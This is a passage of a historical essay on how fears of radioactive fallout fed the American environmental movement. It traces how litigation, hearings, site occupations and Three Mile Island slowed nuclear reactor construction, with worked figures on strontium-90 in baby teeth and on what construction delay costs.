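Nobody in the table gave a more precise date than Conant's "within 50 years". Simpson did best at predicting the effect, which is what a forecaster of capacity most needs to know. He is much less famous than Conant, whose prediction was vaguer but better phrased.

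Conant's fame is partly due to hindsight selection, which means searching many old predictions for the ones that came true. If each of N independent predictions has a probability p of looking right by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 50 predictions and a 5% chance for each, that is 92%, so a single striking success among many attempts is weak evidence of foresight.

Many people made predictions. For the same anniversary in 1951, other chemists predicted the world of 2026, and TIME's *Brave New Universe* lists atomic-powered furnaces and refrigerators among the things they thought people would take for granted. Soon after the war, Conant had asked eight experts how long it would take to develop an atomic plant that could compete with coal. The answers in TIME's *Atoms for Horsepower* include "many days", 15 to 25 years, and a matter of decades, a range so wide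 that at least one expert was likely to be about right.

Which prediction people celebrate also depends on when they look back. The Christian Science Monitor declared Conant vindicated in January 1980, nine months after Three Mile Island, and praised his forecast of solar power. It said the United States could feasibly get 20% of its energy from the sun by 2000. In 2000, all renewable sources together supplied about 6%, and Conant's solar forecast looked like a mistake. Now that solar power is cheap, the forecast looks correct but a few decades early.

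Weinberg recalled many years later that in 1944 Enrico Fermi, who had run the first chain reaction, doubted whether the public would accept an energy source that produced so much radioactivity and material for bombs. If Weinberg's recollection is accurate, Fermi's doubt came before Conant's and was more relevant. But Weinberg was writing after the public had objected, when he had more reason to remember such a remark.

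A correct forecast is less likely to be luck when events bear out the forecaster's reasoning. Simpson's prediction deserves credit on these grounds, and so does Nowotny's account of why information would fail. Conant's prediction is harder to credit because his reasons were mostly about war and sunlight.

### Why the warnings did not reach the forecasts

Some people had therefore forecast the reaction by 1963 at the latest. The claim that nobody did is closer to the truth for the 1950s, when even Conant said little in his speech about opposition to power stations. But the AEC made its largest forecasts between 1967 and 1974, after its own staff and its main suppliers had described a lack of public acceptance as a threat to the industry. The AEC and its suppliers had given the problem to their public relations departments, which were supposed to change people's minds, not estimate how many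 reactors the country would lose if they failed.

Recent experience also made the warnings easy to discount. In April 1970 Seaborg recalled that five years earlier he had expected about 75 GW of nuclear capacity by 1980, and that many people had doubted it. Plants running, under construction or on order had already passed that figure, and the Atomic Energy Commission had roughly doubled its estimate. He concluded that energy forecasts tended to be too low. In 1971, as protests spread, utilities announced plans for 28 more reactors, close to the record, so the opposition did not appear to be reducing orders.

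## How did radioactivity help to produce an environmental movement?

Radioactivity first alarmed Americans as a hazard of factory work. From 1917 the United States Radium Corporation, in New Jersey, employed young women to paint watch dials with luminous radium paint. The women pointed their brushes with their lips. Radium behaves chemically like calcium, as strontium-90 does, so the radium they swallowed settled in their bones. Their jaws decayed, and some of the women died of anaemia or bone cancer. Five dial painters sued in 1927, newspapers took up their cause, and the company settled the following year.

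The alarm did not spread far beyond the workplace. The victims had a known employer that could pay compensation and change its methods, and people who did not paint dials had little reason to feel at risk. Luminous watches stayed on sale for decades. In 1941 an American committee used the dial painters' cases to set a safe limit for radium in a worker's body. In the 1950s scientists worked out limits for strontium-90 partly by comparing it with radium.

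With fallout, the situation was reversed. Few people outside the Pacific became visibly ill from it, but almost everyone on earth received some.

### The Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Marshall Islands. The planners expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT but got 15 million. A Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, was 14 miles outside the official danger area, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The US Navy had set that boundary to keep foreign observers away, not to protect anyone's health. Radioactive ash fell on the 23 crewmen, who came home with radiation sickness. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of liver disease that radiation may have aggravated.

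The ash also fell on Rongelap, an atoll about 110 miles from the explosion, whose people suffered severely. Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations that April to stop the tests. But the world learned of the accident because the fishermen returned to Japan, where the American authorities could not control information as they could in the islands.

The boat's catch had gone to market, and people began to fear that other tuna in Japan was contaminated too. In March the health ministry began checking fish with radiation counters and required any that gave more than 100 counts per minute to be thrown away. A petition against nuclear weapons gathered more than 35 million signatures. In November an AEC scientist told a conference in Tokyo that fish were safe at up to 500 counts. The ministry then announced that its limit was probably too strict and stopped the inspections at the end of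 the year. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million. Hiroko Takahashi, who studied declassified records of the settlement for a chapter of *Living in a Nuclear World* (Bensaude-Vincent, Boudia and Sato, 2022), finds that no new data justified the ministry's change of position. Both governments wanted the matter closed, although people could not identify contaminated tuna without the counters.

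### Making fallout visible

Nobody can see or taste strontium-90, and the amounts in food were far too small to make anyone ill at once. People could learn that they were absorbing it only from someone with instruments, and at first governments had nearly all the instruments. Nestor Herran, in another chapter of the same book, traces the monitoring of fallout to military intelligence. The American network that listened for foreign bombs and sampled the air for their debris detected the first Soviet test in 1949. In the 1950s the AEC's secret Project Sunshine collected air, soil, milk and human bone to find out how much fallout the world could tolerate. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that the project collected more than 1,500 human samples, many from dead children whose parents had not consented.

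The government declassified Project Sunshine's data in 1956. Two years later a United Nations committee published the first world map of strontium-90, based on data from about 350 monitoring stations. Most belonged to the American network, so critics of nuclear tests were using measurements that the armed forces had begun for their own purposes.

Citizens also began to take measurements. In 1959, Consumer Reports published a survey of strontium-90 in milk, but the best-known project was in St. Louis, where the Public Health Service had reported unusually high radioactivity in 1956. Local scientists and residents founded the Committee for Nuclear Information in the spring of 1958. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, its 185 charter members included 36 doctors, 12 members of the clergy and 93 women.

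One of the founders, the Washington University biologist Barry Commoner, argued that a scientist could estimate how much strontium-90 a bomb test would add to milk but had no special authority to decide whether the test was worth it. He saw that as a moral and political question for everyone, so he thought scientists had a duty to give citizens the facts and let them judge. The chemist Linus Pauling, by contrast, organised petitions of scientists against testing, while the AEC told the public that experts had found the risk acceptable.

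### The baby tooth survey

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in the journal Nature that countries collect children's milk teeth and measure the radioactivity in them. A tooth's crown takes up strontium-90 while it forms, around the time of birth, and keeps it. The tooth falls out about six years later, so it can be collected without surgery. The St. Louis committee started collecting teeth that December.

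The physician Louise Reiss directed the survey, and women volunteers did most of the collecting and cataloguing. They gave out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and promoted the survey on children's television. Each donor received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public, reports that the survey collected 10,000 teeth in one month of 1960 and that the laboratory received a federal grant of $197,454. By 1970 the survey had about 320,000 teeth.

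The volunteers recorded where and when each child was born and whether the child had been breast-fed or bottle-fed. Because the quantities of strontium-90 were tiny, the laboratory pooled similar teeth, crushed them and measured the strontium-90 per gram of calcium. It used picocuries, each equal to about two atomic decays a minute. In the teeth of children born in late 1951, the strontium-90 in a gram of calcium produced less than one decay every two minutes.

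The averages below are for the incisors of St. Louis children. The values for 1951 and 1954 are for bottle-fed children and come from Alvarez and Mangano. The others come from Harold Rosenthal, who ran the laboratory.

| Born | Strontium-90 (picocuries per gram of calcium) |
|---|---|
| Late 1951 | 0.19 |
| Late 1954 | 0.59 |
| 1956 | 2.2 |
| 1957 | 2.8 |
| 1958 | 3.5 |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 |

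The last figure is 56 times the first. Other accounts give increases of 30-fold, 50-fold or 20- to 80-fold. They use different years, and the starting level was so close to zero that a small change in it greatly changes the multiple.

Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, found that the amount in a tooth was proportional to the amount in the local milk when the tooth formed:

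strontium-90 in tooth = K × strontium-90 in milk

K, the ratio of the strontium-90 level in a tooth to the level in milk, depends on the kind of tooth. About 32% of an incisor's crown forms before birth and 68% after. A pregnant woman's whole diet contained about 1.6 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as milk did, and about 18% of that level reached the fetus. A bottle-fed baby's teeth took up about 80% of the level in milk. So for an incisor, K = (0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18) + (0.68 × 0.8), or about 0.64, and Rosenthal reports 0.63. *Strontium-90 in deciduous teeth in Finland* reports a correlation of 0.99 between the levels in teeth and milk.

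Because of this relationship, a chemist who knew the level in milk could predict the level in teeth fairly well, so specialists learned less from the survey than its fame suggests. It mattered more to parents because a figure for teeth, unlike the more abstract figure for the region's milk, described what was already in their own children's bones. Parents had not agreed to this exposure and could hardly avoid it, since doctors told them to give their children milk. Supporters of nuclear testing often pointed out that medical X-rays gave Americans a larger dose than fallout did, but patients could refuse an X-ray and benefited medically from having one.

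The survey measured exposure but not harm. Its organisers had hoped to follow the donors' health for 10 to 15 years, but they could not test single teeth accurately enough to determine each child's dose. Later official estimates of the harm are uncertain. Alvarez and Mangano cite one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention of 15,000 fatal cancers among Americans caused by worldwide fallout.

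### The test ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Environment & Society Portal's *The Power of a Book* asserts that the tooth survey convinced President Kennedy to negotiate the treaty. Alvarez and Mangano say the survey played a key role, although Mangano directs the organisation that now owns the teeth.

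The dates support a smaller role for the survey. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that it helped persuade President Eisenhower to suspend testing, but the suspension began in the autumn of 1958, before the volunteers had collected any teeth. Kennedy was already seeking a ban when his science adviser received the survey's results. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both superpowers a reason to reduce tension. The most dramatic results came too late to influence the treaty, because children born in 1963 did not lose their incisors until about 1970. When the Senate debated the treaty, the published results covered children born up to 1957.

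The survey had a better chance of influencing ratification. Eric Reiss, a physician married to the survey's director, testified to the Senate about fallout in August 1963. Commoner recalled that senators received a great many letters from parents and were impressed less by the parents' fear than by their knowledge, because they "knew how to spell 'strontium 90'" and could explain the danger. Commoner had organised the campaign, so he had an interest in this conclusion. Still, Kennedy thought the argument about children would work, since his July speech announcing the treaty warned of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones".

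In *Political Fallout*, Higuchi argues that historians have treated the treaty too narrowly as a step in arms control, when it was also meant to curb radioactive contamination of the earth. The treaty did more to curb contamination than to control arms. The three countries kept building and testing weapons, but they tested underground, and strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within four years, according to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*.

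The treaty left the St. Louis committee without its main issue, and its members turned to other kinds of pollution. They renamed the group the Committee for Environmental Information, and its bulletin eventually became the magazine *Environment*. Commoner became one of the best-known environmentalists in the country, and wrote in *The Closing Circle* (1971) that the AEC had taught him about the environment. The committee is the most direct link between fallout and environmentalism, because the same people applied the same methods to both.

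### Ecology and Project Chariot

The AEC also paid for much of the science that environmentalists later used. It wanted to know where radioactive material went after a test or a leak, so it funded ecologists. Eugene Odum set up a research programme at the AEC's Savannah River plant in South Carolina in the early 1950s, and in 1954 he and his brother Howard studied a coral reef at Eniwetok, another atoll used for bomb tests. Radioactive isotopes were useful to ecologists, who could follow them with a counter from water to plants to animals. *The Fallout of Silent Spring*, notes for a lecture by the historian William Cronon, credits this tracing with letting scientists see how a chemical becomes more concentrated as it moves up a food chain.

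Project Chariot turned some of these ecologists against the AEC. In 1958 the agency proposed using nuclear explosives to blast a harbour out of the coast of north-west Alaska, about 30 miles from the Inupiat village of Point Hope. It hired biologists to study the likely effects. William Pruitt and Leslie Viereck, of the University of Alaska, pointed out that Arctic people were unusually exposed to fallout. Lichens take their nutrients from the air and dust instead of the soil, so they collect fallout efficiently. Caribou eat lichens in winter, and the villagers lived largely on caribou.

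The village council voted against the project, and Pruitt and Viereck accused the AEC of misrepresenting their findings. Both men lost their university posts. Commoner's committee devoted an issue of its bulletin to Chariot in 1961, and conservationists who had campaigned for wilderness and wildlife joined the criticism. The protest was probably only one of the reasons the AEC shelved the plan in 1962. By then a test crater in Nevada had supplied much of the engineering data it wanted, and the harbour had never had an obvious commercial use.

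Chariot brought together people with different concerns. Fallout had been mainly an issue of health and disarmament, and conservation had been mainly about land and animals. In Alaska the same explosion threatened the tundra, the caribou and the people who ate the caribou. Paul Brooks, who was editing Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, co-wrote an article criticizing Chariot in *Harper's* in April 1962.

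### Carson's comparison

Carson published *Silent Spring* that September. Its main subject is pesticides such as DDT, but the first pollutant it names is strontium-90. It mentions the radio operator of the Lucky Dragon and compares pesticides with radiation throughout. In the opening fable, a white powder falls like snow on a town whose birds then disappear. The powder resembles the ash that fell on the fishermen.

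Carson's comparison of pesticides to radioactive fallout explained an unfamiliar hazard through one that readers already knew. Both were invisible, travelled far from where people released them, accumulated in the body, and might cause cancer or genetic damage years later. Carson reported that a pesticide present at about 0.02 parts per million in the water of Clear Lake, California, had reached 1,600 parts per million in the fat of grebes, the diving birds at the top of the food chain. Readers who had followed the strontium-90 debate already knew how traces of a contaminant in grass could end up in a child's bones.

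Carson made the same complaint about consent. *Rhetoric and Response* (Mart, 2010) reports that favourable reviewers most often quoted the passage in which she wrote that people had come into contact with these poisons "without their consent and often without their knowledge".

The historian Ralph Lutts used these similarities to explain the book's success. In *Chemical Fallout* (1985), which Environment & Society Portal's *Further Reading* recommends on why Americans responded to Carson, he argued that years of debate about fallout had prepared the public for *Silent Spring*. Readers could understand pesticides as another kind of fallout, and they had already seen officials play down one invisible poison. On this view, Carson extended an existing fear to pesticides.

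### The case against the fallout explanation

Lutts's argument is strongest on the text of *Silent Spring*, where Carson's debt to the fallout debate is explicit. It is harder to establish how far that debate prepared her readers, because several other events had prepared them too. In 1957 the Department of Agriculture began spraying huge areas against fire ants and gypsy moths. Fish and birds died, farmers and conservationists protested, and residents of Long Island went to court. Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, the government announced that a weedkiller linked to cancer in rats had contaminated some of the cranberry crop, and sales collapsed. In the summer of 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad had prescribed to pregnant women, had caused severe birth defects. Mart considers the pesticide disputes enough to explain why readers and the press were "well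 primed".

Carson's fame also mattered, since her earlier books about the sea had been bestsellers. Murray Bookchin's *Our Synthetic Environment*, which came out a few months before *Silent Spring* and covered both pesticides and radiation, received little attention from the same public. The fallout debate may have made readers receptive, but not to every author. Carson also didn't get her subject from fallout, since she had proposed an article on the dangers of DDT to Reader's Digest in 1945.

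The fallout debate may have delayed a broader environmental consensus in the 1950s. Much of it was an argument between experts about very small risks. If a series of tests gives each person a one-in-100,000 chance of fatal cancer, a supporter of testing can call the risk negligible, as the physicist Edward Teller did when he compared the danger to being an ounce overweight. An opponent can say that the tests will kill 30,000 of the world's three billion people. Both statements are true, and citizens who heard them from rival scientists had no easy way to choose. The Cold War made agreement harder, because critics of testing risked being accused of helping the Soviet Union. A Senate subcommittee questioned Linus Pauling about communist influence on his petition against testing. The debate was also about whether to test bombs, so people who decided that the country needed the tests had no reason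 to draw any lesson about factories or farms.

Chad Montrie rejects the idea that the movement began with Carson. His book *The Myth of Silent Spring*, as summarised by the bookshop Red Emma's, describes environmental protest in parts of the United States from the nineteenth century on, as industry and cities grew. Workers and their neighbours acted through unions, sportsmen's clubs, and racial and ethnic organisations. They could see and smell the pollution they objected to, so they did not need a Geiger counter or a bestselling book to learn about it. If Montrie is right, accounts that start with strontium-90 or *Silent Spring* describe how middle-class Americans joined a cause that others had begun.

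Visible pollution also continued to draw people to environmental causes after the war. Smog killed 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948, and it was a political issue in Los Angeles before most Americans had heard of fallout. In January 1969 an oil well off Santa Barbara, California, blew out and blackened miles of beaches. Senator Gaylord Nelson thought of Earth Day after visiting the area that summer. The historian Samuel Hays, in *Beauty, Health, and Permanence* (1987), emphasised affluence instead. As Americans became richer and better educated, he argued, they wanted clean air, clean water and pleasant surroundings much as they wanted other goods. Affluence helps to explain why support was so broad by 1970, but not why it took the form of distrust of official experts.

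### How far was the movement a product of nuclear technology?

The experience of other countries suggests that fear of fallout was not enough to produce an environmental movement. In 1954, a large part of Japan's population signed the petition against the bomb, but the petition led to a peace movement. Japan's environmental protests grew mainly in the 1960s, around industrial poisoning such as the mercury disease at Minamata. Western Europeans also worried about fallout in the 1950s, but environmental concern there rose after the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled oil off Cornwall in 1967. Histories of French environmentalism barely mention Carson.

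An American environmental movement would probably have emerged without nuclear technology, since smog, oil, pesticides and rising incomes were present anyway, but it would have been different and perhaps later. Fallout gave the movement Commoner and his committee, some of its ecology, and a model of pollution as something invisible and global that experts might be concealing. Campaigners against fallout also won a victory in 1963, which suggested that informed citizens could change government policy on a technical subject.

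Radioactivity helped to produce an environmental movement almost entirely through bombs rather than power stations. In 1963 the United States had only a handful of commercial reactors, and an opponent of fallout could consistently support nuclear power as a peaceful and smokeless use of the atom. Most environmental groups came to oppose reactors only later, but the fallout campaign gave them a reason to distrust the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that would be asking the public to accept reactors.

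## How did the movement turn against reactors, and how did opposition slow them?

In the 1960s many American conservationists preferred reactors to coal plants, which dirtied the air, and to hydroelectric dams, which flooded canyons. David Brower, executive director of the Sierra Club, a leading conservation group, had once recommended building reactors instead of a dam at Echo Park, on the Colorado-Utah border. The club's slogan in the 1950s was "Atoms, not dams", according to an article from the American Nuclear Society. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of regulation quotes a prominent environmentalist who still thought in 1967 that most conservationists "may welcome the coming of nuclear plants".

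This preference came from comparing a reactor with a dam or a coal plant. Once utilities began ordering large reactors by the dozen, people near the sites could instead compare a reactor with having no plant at all.

### Hot water

A power station turns only part of its heat into electricity and has to get rid of the rest. If P is the electrical output and η the efficiency, then:

waste heat = P × (1/η − 1)

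A one-gigawatt reactor that is 33% efficient discards about 2 GW of heat, nearly all of it into its cooling water. A coal plant with the same output that is 40% efficient discards 1.5 GW, and some of that goes up the chimney. Power plants typically returned the water 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which could harm fish and encourage aquatic plants that made the water smell. Cooling towers largely solved the problem, but they cost money and reduced the power plant's output.

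The AEC refused to require cooling towers. Its lawyers argued that Congress had given it authority only over radiation, and its officials feared that a rule for reactors alone would favour coal. The Justice Department and a federal appeals court accepted the legal argument. According to Walker, the refusal caused much ill will. When ten utilities planned the Vermont Yankee plant on the Connecticut River, Vermont and two neighbouring states demanded cooling towers. The attorney general of Massachusetts complained that Vermont would get the money and Massachusetts "will receive hot water". In January 1969 *Sports Illustrated* took the issue to anglers and sailors across the country, in an article that Walker considers distorted but effective.

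On Cayuga Lake in New York, biologists at Cornell University warned that a proposed reactor could permanently damage the lake. The utility estimated that cooling towers would cost $21.3 million. Its critics replied that this would add at most five or six dollars a year to a customer's bill. In April 1969 the company postponed the plant indefinitely, although no court or agency had ordered it to. Other utilities gave in and built the towers because lawsuits and postponements would have cost more. By 1971 most new plants on inland waterways had cooling systems. Even so, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, the dispute played a vital part in turning environmentalists from ambivalence to opposition.

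### Low doses and core cooling

In the autumn of 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, attacked the commission's radiation limits, which Gofman called "legalized murder". They calculated that if every American received the permitted average dose of 0.0017 sievert a year, there would be 17,000 extra cancer cases annually. They later raised the figure to 32,000.

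The AEC replied that the whole nation could not receive the dose it allowed at a plant's fence, and most radiation specialists agreed. In 1968 most plants had released less than 3% of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1% in gases. If risk is proportional to dose, an average exposure of 1% of the limit would imply 170 to 320 cancers a year instead of 17,000 to 32,000, and the real average was even lower. But because plants released so much less than they were allowed to, the limit looked needlessly loose. In June 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100. Many critics doubted that it would enforce the change.

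The dispute over reactor safety did the AEC more damage. A large reactor has an emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. Engineers had once trusted the containment building to hold the radioactivity if everything else failed. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors might breach the building, so safety now depended on the emergency cooling.

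In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy of a real reactor, but nobody had expected the result. The AEC tried to keep the result quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, and hurriedly issued interim rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 by academics in the Boston area, called the rules vague and meaningless, and some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts.

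The AEC then held public hearings, which began in early 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. A coalition of 60 environmental groups took part, with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists. The transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages, and the final rule made only small changes. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, tests completed in 1978 on a purpose-built reactor showed that emergency cooling worked better than expected. The critics had probably overestimated the danger, but they were right that the AEC had been licensing large reactors before anyone had tested their emergency cooling systems.

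### The split in the Sierra Club

The Sierra Club's dispute over reactors began as an argument about scenery. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, had bought land for a nuclear plant in the Nipomo Dunes, which the club wanted as a park. William Siri, the club's president and a biophysicist, negotiated a trade in which PG&E would leave the dunes alone if the club accepted a plant at Diablo Canyon, farther up the coast. The board approved the trade in May 1966 by nine votes to one. Only two directors had seen the canyon, according to the Sierra Club Bulletin (1967). It contained some of the largest live oaks on record, though supporters of the trade described it as a "treeless slot".

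Siri and the photographer Ansel Adams told members that electricity use doubled every decade, so the plants had to go somewhere. They argued that an inland plant of this size would evaporate more than 180,000 acre-feet of water a year, which would lead to more dams in wild country. Frederick Eissler, the director who had voted no, objected to the radiation as well as the site. Siri refused to send members an article on contamination from reactors, because few of them knew enough science to judge it.

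The Sierra Club's members backed its board in April 1967 by 11,341 votes to 5,225. Schrepfer (1992), in *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*, interprets the vote more as loyalty to the organisation than as an opinion about nuclear power. Brower, whom Eissler had helped to convert, kept campaigning against the plant. His opponents also accused him of overspending and insubordination. He lost a board election in 1969, resigned, and founded Friends of the Earth, which opposed reactors and economic growth.

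The club took five more years to reach a similar position. In 1972 it twice declined to oppose nuclear power. The core cooling hearings followed, and news came in November 1973 that government geologists had found a major fault about two and a half miles from the partly built reactors at Diablo Canyon. In early 1974 the board voted to oppose new reactors until governments had dealt with safety, waste, the theft of weapons material, and "energy over-use and unnecessary economic growth". It did not ask for existing plants to close.

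The last of those conditions had little to do with radiation. Siri had accepted the utilities' demand forecasts and asked where to put the plants. Brower and his allies rejected the forecasts and believed that even a cheap, perfectly safe reactor would do harm by making growth easier.

### Calvert Cliffs

Opponents gained their first powerful legal tool from a general environmental law, the National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. It required federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement of environmental effects before any major action. The AEC applied the law narrowly, and a local committee opposed to the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, went to court with the Sierra Club and other national groups.

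Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) describes the rules that opponents challenged. The Atomic Energy Commission would not itself assess environmental effects other than radiation if another agency had already approved them. Its licensing boards would consider such effects only if somebody raised them, and not at all in cases that began before March 1971. If a plant was already under construction, work could continue unchanged until the owner applied to operate it, when changes would be most expensive.

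On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the AEC on every point. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971), Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the agency could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for others to raise objections. He also thought it should move "faster than a funeral procession" in making the orderly transition it wanted.

The court could make the AEC study and weigh the environmental harm a plant would do, but not refuse the plant a licence. Even so, the ruling delayed dozens of other plants by stopping nearly all reactor licensing for about 18 months while the AEC rewrote its rules and prepared the missing statements. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal and told the industry to stop expecting the agency to fight its "political, social, and commercial battles". Calvert Cliffs, the plant at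 issue in the lawsuit, received an operating licence in 1974.

Environmental Law Reporter welcomed the decision but considered the AEC's reading of the water quality clause to be as reasonable as the court's. Congress reversed the court's ruling on that clause in 1972.

### Interventions in licensing

A utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a licence might affect could ask for a hearing at either stage. These intervenors argued before a three-member board, usually a lawyer and two technical experts. They could demand documents, cross-examine the utility's witnesses and appeal to the courts, though they had to pay for their own lawyers and scientists.

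Intervenors almost never won outright. No board refused an operating licence until 1984, at Byron in Illinois, and that plant opened the following year after an appeal. The intervenors' main power was to cause delay. A company with a nearly finished plant was paying interest on everything it had spent, so it had good reason to settle. In 1971 the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan ended a long hearing by agreeing to add cooling towers and equipment to reduce radioactive releases.

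Another Michigan case shows how long a dispute could last. Chief Judge Bazelon recounts that Consumers Power applied in January 1969 to build two reactors at Midland. The AEC granted the permits almost four years later. Bazelon's court sent them back for more study in 1976, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in 1978, holding that judges could not impose procedures that Congress had not required. Construction continued throughout. The company abandoned the plant in 1984, after buildings sank into badly compacted soil and costs soared.

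Walker cites a study that blamed most of the delays up to 1970 on labour problems, late deliveries of reactor vessels and a backlog at the AEC, rather than on opponents. Between 1965 and 1970 the agency's regulatory caseload grew by about 600% and its regulatory staff by about 50%. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Contested hearings became a serious cause of delay only in 1970 and 1971.

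Slow reviews may also have made plants safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical study of American plants, finds that a 1% longer operating-licence review was associated with 0.4% fewer reportable safety events per month. At that rate, a review twice as long would be associated with about 24% fewer events. The correlation holds after many statistical controls, but it may not be causal, because plants with long reviews may have differed in ways the data do not capture.

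### What delay costs

The owners of a new reactor borrow heavily years before they have any electricity to sell. Suppose a plant costs C before interest, and the owner spends it in n equal payments, one at the end of each year, at an interest rate i. The cost on completion is:

(C/n) × ((1 + i)^n − 1) / i

With C at 1,000 million dollars and i at 10%, the cost depends on the schedule as follows.

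| Schedule | Cost when the plant opens (million dollars) |
|---|---|
| Built in 6 years | 1,286 |
| Built in 12 years | 1,782 |
| Built in 6 years, then idle for 6 | 2,278 |

Adding six years to construction, which doubles the time it takes, raises the cost of a plant by almost 500 million dollars, or 39%, even though the concrete and steel are the same. If the delay comes at the end, when the owner has already borrowed all the money, it adds twice as much. A delay before construction begins adds no interest. An objection to an operating licence was therefore much more expensive for a utility than an objection to a site.

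The calculation counts only interest, leaving out redesign and inflation. Plants that took longer to build usually changed as well, because regulators issued new requirements and crews had to rip out finished work. Invention & Technology reports that one firm counted 145 new regulations during the 1970s. If prices rise by 6% a year, a 10% interest rate is only about 4% in real terms. At that rate, the plant costs $1,105 million if it takes six years to build and $1,252 million if it takes twelve, a difference of 13%.

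Actual schedules lengthened by about this much. The average time to build a reactor rose from 5.5 years for those ordered in 1967 to 8.5 years for those ordered in 1974, and the projected time reached 12 years in 1980. Coal plants still took about five years. For reactors ordered in 1974, interest and inflation made up nearly half of the average cost of $730 million. These figures don't separate the delay that opponents caused from the delay that regulators, contractors and utilities caused on their own.

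### State moratoria

American states had little power over reactor safety. In 1969, Minnesota tried to limit a plant's radioactive releases to about 3% of what the AEC allowed, but the courts ruled that only the federal government could regulate radiation. States did control land use, electricity prices and decisions about whether they needed a new power station.

California used those powers in June 1976. Days before voters decided on Proposition 15, which would have imposed strict conditions on new and existing reactors, the legislature passed milder laws. Voters then rejected the proposition by two to one. One of the new laws, as quoted in the Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026), barred further nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven method for the "permanent and terminal disposition" of high-level waste. In 1978, the state's energy commission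 relied on this law to reject Sundesert, a plant proposed for the desert near the Arizona border.

PG&E, which had hoped to build ten nuclear plants along the coast, challenged the law, arguing that it was really a safety rule. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting California's argument that its concern was economic because a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down or pay heavily for storage. Several other states passed similar laws. Most acted after utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors, so the laws directly cancelled few plants but made it harder to resume building. California's condition remains unmet, and ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reports that legislators recently turned a bill to end the moratorium into a study.

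### Wyhl and Seabrook

Some opponents had no licence hearing to delay and no legislature on their side, so they occupied the construction site. The most successful occupation was at Wyhl, a village among the vineyards of south-west Germany. In January 1975, 55% of its voters agreed to sell land for a reactor. But wine growers in the surrounding district feared that steam from the cooling towers would bring fog and spoil their grapes. When construction began in February, several hundred people occupied the site. Police removed them with water cannon two days later. That weekend about 28,000 people came to protest, and many broke through the fence and stayed. They held the site for most of the year.

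The occupiers at Wyhl could stop the bulldozers only as long as the state government was unwilling to use force to clear the site. It was unwilling partly because the governing Christian Democrats depended on conservative rural voters like the wine growers. The occupation gave opponents time to go to court. In 1977 judges in Freiburg withdrew the building permit because the design lacked protection against a burst reactor vessel. A higher court restored the permit in 1982, but by then the state government no longer thought it needed the plant soon, and never built it.

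Wyhl inspired the Clamshell Alliance, a New England group that tried the same tactic at Seabrook, on the coast of New Hampshire. In early May 1977 about 2,000 people occupied the construction site, and police arrested 1,414 of them. The state held many of them in armouries for up to two weeks, which drew national news coverage. But the governor strongly supported the plant, and construction continued.

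The opponents had more success when they campaigned on electricity bills. The utility wanted its customers to start paying for Seabrook before the plant produced any power. Governor Meldrim Thomson vetoed a ban on such charges and lost the 1978 election largely over the issue, and the legislature passed a ban the next year. The utility then had to borrow to pay its interest and went bankrupt in 1988.

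### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. An indicator light showed the operators only that the valve had received a signal to close. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. People living within ten miles received an average radiation dose equal to about 3% of their yearly dose from natural sources.

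The company first told the public there was no danger, then had to correct itself. Two days into the accident, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident. Until then, about 60% of Americans had favoured building more nuclear plants and 30% had opposed it. Immediately after the accident, they were evenly divided.

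The psychologist Paul Slovic had been studying why people fear some hazards more than others. *Perception of Risk* (1987), his summary of this research, describes an exercise in which several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by riskiness. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths a year. Yet the students and League members estimated that, in a normal year, nuclear power caused fewer deaths than any of the other 29.

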